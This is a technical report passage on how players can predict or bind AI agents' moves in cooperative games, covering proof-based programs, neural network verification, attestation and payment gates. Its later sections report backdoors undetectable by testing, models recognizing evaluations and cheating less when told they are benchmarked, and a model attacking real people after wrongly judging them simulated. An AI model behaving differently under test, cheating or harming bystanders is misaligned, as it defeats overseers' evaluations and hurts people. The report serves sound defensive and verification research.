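Programs predict moves instead of comparing text so that they can cooperate with programs that other people wrote, and several results show that this works. Critch proved that two different programs with different budgets cooperate if both budgets are large enough and each program cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will. Each program's search limit also has to increase with the length of the other's code. Barasz and colleagues add that the programs can use different proof systems, even ones that contradict each other, as long as both systems include a common core strong enough for the argument from Löb's theorem.

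*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* compares five designs.

| Program | When it cooperates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | The counterpart's text is identical to its own | Defects against the other four |
| DupocBot | It proves that the counterpart cooperates | Also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, earning 3 when it could earn 5 |
| CIMCIC | It proves that if it cooperates, the counterpart does too | With a limited budget, its match with CupodBot is unsolved |
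| PrudentBot | It proves that the counterpart cooperates with it and defects against a program that always defects | May fail with a limited budget |
| ε-grounded Fair Bot | Always with probability ε, and otherwise if the simulated counterpart cooperates | A program that always defects exploits it with probability ε |

The last four all cooperate with one another, and each pair is in equilibrium. For example, DupocBot cooperates with the ε-grounded Fair Bot if there is a proof that the Fair Bot cooperates. The Fair Bot either cooperates outright or copies DupocBot's move, so it cooperates if DupocBot does. Therefore, if there is a proof that the Fair Bot cooperates, it does cooperate, and Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists.

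The ε-grounded Fair Bot sometimes cooperates even with a program that always defects, so PrudentBot must be adjusted to accept a counterpart that defects against such a program with probability at least θ, where θ is at most 1 − ε. If ε is 0.1 and θ is 0.95, PrudentBot defects against the Fair Bot, which still cooperates with PrudentBot 10% of the time.

These results mostly ignore limits on proof length. Such limits make little difference for DupocBot, but they matter for PrudentBot because its second test often requires a proof that some other search fails. Without length limits, PrudentBot can run this test in a stronger proof system that assumes the first is free of contradictions. Duclaux and colleagues found that when PrudentBot has a single limited budget for both tests, its matches with DupocBot, CIMCIC and a copy of itself depend on the unsolved problem about proof lengths. Each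 match ends in either mutual cooperation or mutual defection, but nobody yet knows which. DupocBot is therefore the better choice for a builder who needs a guarantee, even though it earns less against programs that always cooperate.

All the proof-based programs also need counterparts whose code they can reason about. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* points out that proving anything about a counterpart's output may be difficult or impossible if the counterpart is a large neural network. Simulation still works in that case if the player has the network's weights and can run them on the inputs the network will receive in the game.

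## Predicting the move from neural network weights

A player who has a network's weights and exact input can find the output by running the network. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored weights, adds them up and passes the sums through a simple function to the next layer. The amount of work depends only on the network's design and the length of the input, so every run ends after a known number of steps and Rice's theorem doesn't apply.

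A language model makes one pass for every token it writes. If the measured code stops it after a set number of tokens, the whole answer also takes a limited amount of work. A player with the same weights, input, seed and arithmetic can produce that answer before the game.

The harder question is what the network does on every input it might receive. Suppose the network computes a score for each move, z_C(x) and z_D(x), and plays the move with the higher score. The player wants to know that

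z_C(x) − z_D(x) > 0 for every x in X,

where X contains every input that shows a cooperative counterpart. The player also wants the reverse for inputs that show a defector. For a language model X is finite, so trying every input would settle the question in principle. But a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different texts of 1,000 tokens. The obstacle is now the cost of an answer, since an answer always exists and a slow enough method would find it.

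### Why a claim about every input is hard to prove

Most research on this problem concerns ReLU networks, which use the function max(0, z) between layers. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A very small example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), z_C − z_D = 1.5 − h₁ − h₂.

To check whether this network always cooperates, we can first bound each part separately. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so the difference in scores is at least −0.5, which is too low to prove that the network always cooperates. This bound is loose because h₁ and h₂ can't both be 1, so we split the problem into two cases. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ is 0 and the difference is at least 0.5. If x₁ < x₂, then h₁ is 0 and the same bound holds, so the network always cooperates.

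The best verifiers compute bounds and split the problem wherever the bounds are too loose. Once every ReLU is fixed as on or off, the network is linear and the question is easy. But a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, which for 300 ReLUs is about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but every known method for finding one, or for proving that none exists, takes exponential time in the worst case.

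It is easy to build networks whose behavior is hard to predict. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe test problems made from 3-SAT puzzles. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of conditions on yes-or-no variables, with three ways to meet each condition, and the task is to find out whether any choice of values meets them all. Edoardo Manino turned 100 of these puzzles into networks with a single hidden layer, whose outputs meet the test conditions only if the input solves the puzzle. An operator could use the same method to make an agent that defects only when the configuration file contains a solution. A player who could quickly tell, for every such agent, whether it ever defects could also quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle.

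### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The annual competition has grown. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 sets of problems, while the 2026 edition had 13 tools and 30 sets. The 2026 main track contained 3,373 problems, each with a network, a claim and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%), proving the claim in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, settled 3,108.

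These success rates depend on which networks and claims the organizers included.

| Problem set | Parameters | Claim to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Cersyve (control systems) | 1,000 to 4,000 | Two safety properties hold for every state within set limits |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | The advice meets a requirement across a range of five inputs |
| SafeNLP (text) | 4,000 | Reworded versions of a sentence stay in the same class |
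| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changing each color value by at most 1/255 leaves the label unchanged |
| VGGNet16 (images) | 138 million | Small changes to between one pixel and all of them leave the label unchanged |

The claims about the largest network concerned inputs close to particular images. A player's claim is closer to those in Cersyve, which cover the whole input space, but the networks there have at most a few thousand parameters and six inputs. The transformers in the table had only two or three layers, and GPT-OSS-20B, one of the models whose cooperation changed with the length of their history, has over 250,000 times as many parameters as they do.

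Text input adds a further difficulty. In SafeNLP, a language model first converts each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network classifies the numbers. The proof covers a box that contains the numbers for a set of known rewordings. Nobody verified the language model, so a new rewording might fall outside the box. The same problem applies to an agent that reads its counterpart's messages, because the counterpart chooses the wording and might choose one that the proof doesn't cover.

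A builder can make weights easier or harder to verify. The tool Relusplitter produces test problems by rewriting a network into an equivalent one on which proofs are harder. A hostile builder could use it to discourage inspection. Some training methods make proofs easier, though they don't remove the difficulty. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with such a method and gave the verifier α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 claims about them. It ran out of time on 5% of all the claims, and on 14% of those about the worst network.

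Verifiers also make mistakes. The organizers counted one incorrect or unsupported result from α,β-CROWN and 94 from the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT. They hope to eventually require a checkable proof whenever a tool reports that no counterexample exists. A player could then check a proof about a network much as they would check a proof about code.

Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while the real network rounds. An input very close to the point where the network switches moves could then produce D despite the proof. A player can guard against this by asking for a proof that z_C − z_D exceeds a margin larger than the rounding error, instead of just zero.

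The 2026 competition introduced a new format for claims, VNN-LIB 2.0, that can describe several runs of one network. A player could use it to state that an attested agent's network makes the same move on (x, s) as on (x, s′) for any two files s and s′ the operator might load. This is the non-interference property from the discussion of source code. A verifier might be able to prove it for a small network with numerical inputs.

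### Memory and tools bring undecidability back

An agent usually calls its model many times, stores the outputs and includes them in later inputs. This loop can make the agent as hard to analyze as any program.

A Turing machine, the standard model of a computer, consists of a small table and an unlimited tape. For each internal state and tape symbol, the table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. A network can reproduce such a table, and the agent's memory can serve as the tape. In 2023 Dale Schuurmans put a short fixed program around an existing language model, Flan-U-PaLM, and gave the model an external memory. Without any change to its weights, the model carried out the steps of a universal Turing machine, which can run any computation.

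Someone could therefore use a network and a loop to build the agent from the proof of Rice's theorem, which cooperates only if an arbitrary computation finishes. A tool that runs code has the same effect more directly, because the model can write a program and base its move on the output.

With a step limit, a player who knows every input, including the tools' answers, can again find the move by running the agent. Proofs are still much harder than for a single pass, because after the first step the model's input includes text that the model wrote. A proof about the final move therefore has to cover every memory the agent could create. A builder who wants a predictable agent should have the model choose the move in one short answer, with no tools and no stored memory.

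### Hidden behavior that tests can't find

Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved in 2022 that whoever trains a network can hide behavior in it that no efficient test will detect. The network behaves normally except on inputs that its trainer knows how to prepare. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size.

What they proved depends on what the tester can see:

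- If the tester can only send inputs and read outputs, the result applies to any classifier, assuming that secure digital signatures exist. Finding even one input on which the altered network differs from the honest one is then computationally infeasible.
- If the tester has the weights and the training data, the result applies to certain simple kinds of network. It assumes that particular mathematical problems are hard to solve, as much of modern cryptography does.

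Under the first result, an operator who trained the model can make the agent deviate without the player detecting it, however often the player tests the agent. The second result holds even when the trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data. A signed record of the training therefore doesn't rule out hidden behavior unless it also shows that nobody could choose the random numbers.

Neither result shows how common such networks are, and the second does not cover ordinarily trained language models. Later work has extended the threat and found defenses. In 2024 Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues extended the result about testers with full access to cover more kinds of networks, including language models, but only if the trainer publishes the model in a scrambled form that relies on strong cryptographic assumptions. A player can reasonably refuse weights in that form.

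In 2024, Goldwasser and other colleagues showed that one can sometimes remove hidden behavior without detecting it. Their method works when the correct behavior is mathematically simple, such as a nearly linear function. Paul Christiano and colleagues that year studied attackers whose method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger. A defender can then recognize the trigger when it is used if the network belongs to a class that is easy enough to learn, but cannot do this for programs in general.

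A complete verifier would find hidden behavior if it had enough time, because it covers every input. Finding no bad inputs in a partial search is much weaker evidence that none exist. One set of problems in the 2026 competition contains planted counterexamples that the usual search methods tend to miss, so the organizers can catch verifiers that wrongly report a proof.

### What cooperative trials are worth

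Most players will have to test a large model by querying it, because they can't prove anything about it. Duclaux and colleagues give querying a model without access to its weights as an example of partial transparency.

Suppose the trials closely resemble the game. Let r be the unknown probability that the agent cooperates on such inputs, and suppose the player initially considers every value of r from 0 to 1 equally likely. After n trials that all end in cooperation, the probability that the agent cooperates next time is

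∫₀¹ rⁿ⁺¹ dr / ∫₀¹ rⁿ dr = (n + 1)/(n + 2).

A more cautious player can use r = 0.05^(1/n), the lowest r at which n cooperative moves in a row would occur at least 5% of the time.

| Cooperative trials | Estimate for the next move | Cautious lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.917 | 0.741 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.970 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

The player also needs to estimate d, the chance that the agent would notice the player's defection. To do this, the player runs trials of the agent against a defecting version of the player's program and counts how often the agent defects in response. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, ten successful trials of each kind are enough to justify cooperating. They give a lower limit of 0.74 for both q and d, and at that q, cooperating is the better choice if d is at least 0.59.

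Higher stakes require many more cooperative trials. If cooperating with a defector brings −100, a player needs 299 cooperative trials to put the lower limit for q at 0.99. The smallest sufficient d is then 0.76, and 11 successful trials against a defecting program are enough to establish it.

These figures assume independent trials. If the seed and arithmetic are fixed, running the same input a hundred times gives the same answer every time and counts as one trial. The player should vary everything that could vary in the game, including the wording, the order of the messages and the contents of the operator's file.

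### When the agent can recognize a test

The calculation fails if the agent can tell a trial from the game. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the agent has a hidden switch and will cooperate in every trial and defect in the game. With the same starting assumptions about all other agents, the probability of cooperation in the game after n cooperative trials is

99(n + 1) / [(n + 100)(n + 2)].

This is 0.83 after 10 trials, 0.49 after 100 and 0.09 after 1,000. More testing makes the player less confident because an agent with a switch always passes, while few of the other agents pass a thousand trials in a row. The fall depends on nearly perfect cooperators being rare. If all the other agents always cooperate, the chance of a switch stays at 1%, and clean trials don't reduce it under any assumption about those agents.

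An agent can behave differently in tests even without a planted switch. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Suspicion alone doesn't change a move, but it limits what the tests can show. At that rate, only about 40 of 1,000 trials would show how the model acts when it hasn't considered that possibility.

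The effect of suspicion on behavior is harder to gauge. Anthropic examined transcripts of its own tests with tools that read a model's internal state. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, these tools connected awareness of a test to a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the size of the effect or whether it made the behavior better or worse.

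In a small experiment on this effect, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat, then added a line at the start of the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* reports that the line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, this comparison covered one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. If an agent's moves in a game shifted as much as Fable 5.2's cheating did, a player who announced the test would estimate q at 0.93 when it was really 0.66.

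Models can also mistake real events for a test. During one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Asking an agent what it would do is therefore a poor way to predict its move.

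A builder can make tests more informative by limiting what the model sees. If measured code gives the model only a standard form with the payoffs and the result of the counterpart's check, the player can test the model on exactly the text it will receive in the game. The model then cannot tell from its input whether it is in a test or the game. If the form has only a few possible versions, the player can test them all.

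### What interpretability adds

Interpretability researchers study how a model computes its output from its input. A full account of how a model chooses would let a player predict its move on new inputs, but no such account exists for large models.

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years working toward a complete explanation of a model's mechanisms. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey) reported that this had proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text was working better. It announced that the team was concentrating on work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith) reports that Google DeepMind's team had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier.

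The new tools interpret particular runs of a model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that converts a model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, into ordinary sentences. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present the J++ lens, which lists concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. The lens recovers the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions, although Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe the work as preliminary. Their code and fitted lenses are public, so a player who has the weights of a supported model can use them.

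A player could use such a tool during trials to see whether a cooperative move resulted from the payoffs and the counterpart's program or from a guess that the game was a test. A trial in which the move resulted from that guess should count for little. The tool can't show what the model would do on an untried input, and a behavior that needs a secret trigger may leave nothing for the tool to detect until the trigger appears.

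Reading the model's written reasoning is easier but becoming less useful. Lindsey notes that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) finds that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

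Anthropic's monitors for its deployed models already use tools that translate internal activity. Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defense. A player can use their readings to adjust q up or down after testing, but the readings don't justify treating q as 1. If the weights are secret, only their owner can take the readings, and the player needs separate evidence that the owner did so honestly.

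### Policies written in words

Some builders write an agent's policy in ordinary language for a model to carry out, so anyone can read it. Glass's Open-Strategy Dictator Game shows how much the agent's move then depends on the model.

Claude Opus 4.6 made the original 81 decisions, which cover every pairing of the nine strategy documents, including each one with itself. Glass then had two other models decide the same cases.

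| Models compared | Same decision | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 79 of 81 | 97.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5 | 78 of 81 | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 | 76 of 81 | 93.8% |

The three models disagreed on five of the 81 decisions, or 6%. However, 18 of the 81 came from two strategies that always share or always take, which leave nothing to interpret. Among the other 63, the models disagreed on 8%. The documents were also short and written to be understood. A hostile author could look for wording that different models interpret differently.

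All five disputes were about how to classify the other player's attitude to third parties. One strategy, for example, refuses to share with players who are too generous to defectors, and the models disagreed about which players were too generous. An average agreement rate is of little use to someone facing one of these cases, because changing the model reverses the decision.

Even a text that all three models interpret the same way may not determine the decision. The Mirror strategy shares if and only if the other player would share with it. When Mirror meets a copy of itself, mutual sharing and mutual taking both satisfy this rule. The models chose sharing. According to Glass, this is probably what the strategy's author intended, because strategies of this type traditionally begin by cooperating. But the models made that choice, and another model could follow the same text and take.

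Knowing that both policies are cooperative isn't enough to predict their moves either. A strategy called Chivalry treats each player as that player would treat someone who always shares. Another, Cooperation Coalition, takes from players who always share, because their generosity rewards defectors. Both share with ordinary cooperators and punish defectors, yet they take from each other.

These results mean that a hash of an attested agent's prompt can identify its policy only together with a hash of the model. Two agents with the same measured prompt can make opposite moves if one operator uses GPT-5.6 Sol and the other uses Claude Fable 5.

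The model can also change partway through a series of games without the operator doing anything. In eight of the rounds assigned to Claude Fable 5, its safety filters wrongly flagged Chivalry's harmless strategy document as a cybersecurity risk, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. In a real game the counterpart supplies some of the text, so it could word its messages to trigger the filter and have a different model choose the move. A player who relies on a written policy should therefore also check that the code never lets another model answer.

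## Attesting a rule that fixes the move

A player who can't predict what a large model will do can still make a deal with it if a smaller program chooses the model's move. The model may negotiate and plan, but the player needs to examine only the rule that turns agreed facts into C or D. Researchers have worked on attesting rules and properties since 2004, and their designs differ mainly in who vouches that the property holds.

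### Properties in place of hashes

*Semantic Remote Attestation* (Haldar, Chandra and Franz, 2004) pointed out that people want assurance about a program's behavior, but attestation certifies only which file is running. Lists of approved hashes also become unmanageable as software changes. Users can install any subset of a program's patches, so ten independent patches allow 1,024 versions.

Their alternative is a trusted virtual machine, which, like Java's, runs programs written in portable code. Ordinary attestation identifies the virtual machine and its libraries by hash. The virtual machine then checks or enforces a property of the application inside it and reports the result. The distant party can supply the checking code. In one prototype, a server sent a small checker to computers on a file-sharing network. The checker read each outgoing message and checked that a computer announcing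 itself gave its own address, and that a computer offering a file really had it. Any file-sharing program that met these conditions could pass. Sending 5,000 messages took about ten seconds with or without the checker. The researchers had no trusted hardware, so the prototype's chain of certificates started from the operating system.

In *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, a proposal from the same year, Sadeghi and Stüble were concerned instead that powerful companies would use hashes to shut out alternative software such as Linux. In their scheme, a trusted third party evaluates a configuration and signs a certificate that it has a certain property. The platform compares the certificate with its own measurement and reports to the other side only that the property holds. After an update, the platform needs a new certificate, but the other side's requirement stays the same.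 Someone must also withdraw certificates when a flaw is found, and Sadeghi and Stüble considered short expiry dates a simple but unsatisfying solution.

A player who relies on a trusted virtual machine can read the check it performs. With a certificate, the agent's code can stay secret, but the player has to trust the evaluator's judgment. Sadeghi and Stüble considered it difficult, if not impossible, to derive such properties automatically, and suggested proof-carrying code as a long-term solution.

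In *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, Asokan describes two systems, Laminator and PAL\*M, that apply the idea to AI models. A measured program trains, tests or runs a model inside a TEE and signs hashes of the inputs and the result. PAL\*M added between 0.12% and 10.11% to the time it takes to evaluate a language model, while a purely cryptographic proof of a language model's answer takes about 13 minutes. The signed hashes establish where a result came from, but a player still needs a rule that connects the result to a move.

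### A measured wrapper around a private agent

Jin and colleagues' proof-of-guardrail attests a rule that applies to everything an agent sends out. The measured wrapper passes each message to the developer's private agent and applies the public guardrail to the reply and, where relevant, to the agent's tool calls. Each reply comes with an attestation quote containing a hash of the message and the reply. These quotes exposed every simulated tampering attempt.

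Running the guardrails and generating replies took 25% to 38% longer than without a TEE. Each attestation took another 98 milliseconds to produce and 5 to verify. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for an ordinary one that could run the same agent, mainly because the enclave has to keep its whole software environment in memory.

Jin and colleagues give three reasons why proving that a guardrail ran doesn't prove that an agent is safe. First, guardrails make mistakes. Llama Guard 3 missed nearly half of the unsafe messages, and only about 59% of the messages it flagged were unsafe. Second, a malicious developer can read the public guardrail, search for harmful replies that it lets through, and build an agent that produces them. Third, the agent runs inside the same TEE as the wrapper. If a flaw in the wrapper lets the agent execute commands there, the agent can avoid the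 guardrail without changing the measurement. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers load only prompts and other text that can't execute.

A filter that only blocks forbidden replies leaves the agent free to play C or D. A wrapper could instead allow exactly one move in each situation, leaving the agent no choice.

### Test scores, observed actions and promised moves

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) describes another design, which attests a model's test results. The model's owner and an auditor each send encrypted files to a TEE, which runs the auditor's test on the model. Neither side sees the other's files, so the owner can't train the model on the questions. The TEE signs a statement that links the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data to the score. When someone later uses the model, another TEE checks that its hash matches the audited model's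 and signs each reply together with the prompt and the score.

This gives a player trustworthy trial results for a model with secret weights. The results are still averages. In one test the model gave toxic replies in 2.4% of cases, but a user can't predict from that score whether the next reply will be toxic. A model can also behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. The prototype ran a compressed Llama model with 8 billion parameters on ordinary processors and produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect confidential graphics processors to reduce the overhead to as little as a factor of five.

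In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) describe AEGIS, a system they built for supercomputing centers to attest what an agent has done. It watches for agents that hostile text has taken over. A probe in the operating system's kernel records when the agent opens files, contacts other machines or starts programs. Every second, a collector signs the record and sends it to a verifier, which compares it with a profile of permitted files, addresses, tools and data volumes. AEGIS can then slow, suspend or end the agent's job.

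AEGIS detected all four types of attack in every trial, about half a second after they began. By then the agents had sent out a median of 50 to 519 bytes, depending on the attack. A move in the Prisoner's Dilemma fits in one byte, so in a one-shot game AEGIS would report a defection only after it had happened. In a long collaboration, early detection could limit the loss. Li and colleagues also assume that the kernel, the collector and the job scheduler are honest. A supercomputing center can assume this about its own machines, but a player can assume it about a counterpart's machines only if the measurement covers those components too.

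*Lean-Verified Handshake*, a 2026 workshop paper by Ondras, presents a wrapper through which agents make binding promises to play C or D. Ondras proves in Lean that promising C is never worse than promising D, and sometimes better, in any game whose payoffs are ordered as in a Stag Hunt. In a Stag Hunt, the best reply to cooperation is to cooperate, and players defect only because they fear that the other will. Lowering the payoff for defecting against a cooperator from 5 to 2 would turn this report's standard game into a Stag Hunt. The theorem doesn't cover the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting against a cooperator has a higher payoff than cooperating. It also assumes a truthful oracle, a source that reports correctly to the wrapper, and Ondras only sketches how TEE attestation would fit in.

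| Design | What it establishes | What it assumes | What it leaves open in a one-shot game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-guardrail | A public filter processed this reply | The agent can't get around the wrapper | Which permitted move the agent will choose |
| Attestable audits | This model earned this score and wrote this reply | The hardware vendor is honest | Whether the next move will match the average |
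| AEGIS | The agent's recorded actions stayed within a profile | The kernel, collector and scheduler are honest, and the profile is complete | Anything the agent does before detection |
| Lean-Verified Handshake | Promising C is never worse than promising D in a Stag Hunt | Every agent uses the wrapper, and the oracle is truthful | The Prisoner's Dilemma |

### A payment gate for the Prisoner's Dilemma

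The gate below is a small attested program that makes a payment if the counterpart presents a matching gate, and otherwise lets the payment return to its owner. It does not come from the literature.

Suppose two firms, A and B, each hold vouchers for another company's service. Each firm's vouchers are worth 2 to that firm and 4 to the other, and both firms start with a payoff of 1. If they exchange vouchers, each ends with 1 − 2 + 4 = 3. If neither hands over its vouchers, each keeps 1. If only one does, it ends with −1 and the other with 5. Handing over the vouchers is C and keeping them is D, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a lone cooperator gets −1 instead of 0.

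1. The firms agree on terms, which list the two deposits, a deadline and a unique number for the deal.
2. Each firm starts a copy of the gate in a TEE and gives it the terms. The gate creates a signing key that never leaves the TEE.
3. Each firm deposits its vouchers with a payment service, on the condition that only its own gate's key can release them. The service returns any unreleased deposit at the deadline.
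4. Each gate sends the other its public key and a quote. The quote's custom data is a hash of the key and the terms.
5. If the quote it receives is valid and shows the same measurement and terms as its own, the gate signs an order to pay. Otherwise it signs nothing.

```python
own = measurement(get_quote("self"))
terms = receive("operator")
key = new_signing_key()
quote = get_quote(hash(public(key), terms))
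send("counterpart", (quote, public(key)))
peer_quote, peer_key = receive("counterpart")
if (valid(peer_quote)
        and measurement(peer_quote) == own
        and custom_data(peer_quote) == hash(peer_key, terms)):
    send("payments", sign(key, pay(terms, peer_key)))
```

The operator supplies the terms after launch, so they start outside the attested boundary. Hashing them into the custom data lets the other gate confirm that both gates use the same terms.

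The result also depends on whether the payment service carries out each order as it arrives or waits for both and exchanges the deposits in one step. If it waits, it returns both deposits when either order is missing at the deadline or names a key that doesn't control the other deposit. The table gives A's payoff first.

| Event | Orders take effect separately | Orders take effect only as a pair |
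|---|---|---|
| Both quotes arrive and match | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| B runs a different program, sends no quote or uses other terms | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Hostile text takes over B's agent after both deposits are in place | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| B runs a matching gate but never makes a deposit | −1, 5 | 1, 1 |
| B's operator shuts its gate down after sending the quote | −1, 5 | 1, 1 |
| B's operator blocks A's quote or its own gate's order | −1, 5 | 1, 1 |
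| B's operator sends the quote of a second copy, whose key doesn't control the deposit | −1, 5 | 1, 1 |

With separate orders, four kinds of cheating succeed even though both sides can show genuine, matching quotes. Pairing the orders stops all four, because B can no longer receive A's vouchers without giving up its own. If the payment service breaks its own rules, any outcome is possible, so both firms have to trust it.

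A plain exchange through this service wouldn't need the gates, since each firm could sign its own conditional order. The gates become useful when the payment depends on something the service can't check, such as whether the counterpart's data file passes an agreed test inside the TEE. They also keep a firm's own agent from changing the move after the deposit.

### What the gate does to the threshold

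With paired orders, a player who uses the gate gets 3 if the counterpart completes the exchange and 1 if it doesn't. If the counterpart completes it with probability q, using the gate brings 1 + 2q on average, which is more than the 1 from staying out whenever q is above zero. In the original game, cooperating could be the better choice only if q was at least one third and the player's own defection had a good chance of being noticed. Here a player's defection automatically cancels the other side's payment, so d, the chance of being noticed, is effectively 1.

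Small fees and rare failures raise the threshold only slightly. If using the gate carries a fee of k, the condition becomes q ≥ k/2, so a fee of 0.1 gives a threshold of 5%. If there is no fee but the payment service fails with probability z and leaves the player with −1, the condition is q ≥ z/(1 − z), so the threshold is about 1% when z is 1%.

Firms may not use the gate, because mutual defection remains an equilibrium, as in the games that Duclaux and colleagues studied. A firm that opens a gate alone gains nothing and may lose the fee. The firms first have to agree to use the same version of a gate, since two versions with different hashes would refund each other.

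### Why the agent's weights no longer matter

An agent's move is usually a = f(x, s, e), where s is secret data and e is the answers from outside services. The gate's order depends only on x, which here consists of the terms and the counterpart's key and quote. No text from the model reaches the `if` statement, so two agents with opposite inclinations make the same move once their deposits are in place. The order requires three yes-or-no tests to succeed, so a player can check all eight combinations by hand and confirm that only one leads to payment.

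The model still decides whether to propose a deal and on what terms. If the model refuses, both firms keep 1, and the counterpart is no worse off than if it had never negotiated.

This works only if the agent can't interfere with the gate. The agent should run outside the gate's TEE, or in a sandbox inside it, so that it can't read the signing key or issue orders itself. The payment account must also have no password or recovery option that would let the agent or its operator withdraw the deposit early.

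Separating the two programs also reduces the problem with patches that Haldar and colleagues described. A firm can update its agent every day without changing the gate's hash, and the gate is short, so it should rarely need updating.

### Contracts that cover many actions

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a gate for longer agreements. The agent runs inside a program called the Airlock, which both parties identify by remote attestation before they sign the contract. Anyone can host it. The Airlock holds whatever the contract protects, such as money or a passport, and the agent can affect the outside world only through the tools that the contract lists. For every tool call, the agent must supply a proof that the call respects the contract, and the Airlock makes the call only if it verifies the proof.

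Let C(s) mean that state s meets the contract's conditions, and let D(i, s, s′) mean that using the tool with input i in state s can lead to state s′. The proof must establish that

- C(s′) holds for every s′ with D(i, s, s′), and
- at least one such s′ exists.

The agent may not know the exact state, so the proof has to cover every state that meets the conditions and fits what the agent can see. Without the second requirement, the agent could get approval for a call that the tool's model doesn't describe, because the first requirement is automatically true when the model allows no outcome.

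In the paper's example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights and obtain a visa. The agent may spend at most 2,000 euros, book only hotels rated 7 or higher, and send the family's passport only to the consulate. It first tries to book a partner hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so the agent can't prove that it qualifies, and the Airlock doesn't book it. The agent later books another hotel for 900 euros. It could then prove that a further booking of 1,100 euros stays within the budget, but not one of 1,200. Once the agent proves that the bookings and the visa are in place, the Airlock pays the agency's 300-euro fee without asking the family. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the fee back.

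Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the conditions hold whatever the agent does, even if it is hostile, and they formalize the framework in Lean. The guarantee assumes that the models of the tools are accurate and that the agent can't bypass the Airlock. An agent that can't find a proof can't make the call, which protects the client but may leave the job unfinished. The paper doesn't measure how often agents would find proofs in time. It covers only contracts with one acting agent and leaves those with several to later work.

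### Where the gap returns

A gate fixes one move, or one set of actions, and leaves everything else the agent does as unpredictable as before. Firm B could complete the voucher exchange and then use what it learned in the negotiations to take A's customers. Ciliberto and colleagues note that an agent also reveals its observations when it sends them to an outside model service, even if every tool call needs a proof. Formal proofs don't establish that a gate catches every action. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) also uses Lean to check its formal core, but explicitly assumes that the monitor catches every relevant action in a real system.

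Some moves, such as filing a lawsuit, can't pass through a gate. A program can't stop a firm from suing, but it can hold a bond that the firm loses if someone reports the suit to the gate and proves it. If suing brings the firm r, and v is the chance that the suit is reported and proved, the bond b deters the firm when vb ≥ r. With r = 2 and v = 0.8, the bond has to be at least 2.5. The gate then depends on whoever reports the suit, and the other firm can still suffer the harm before it receives compensation.

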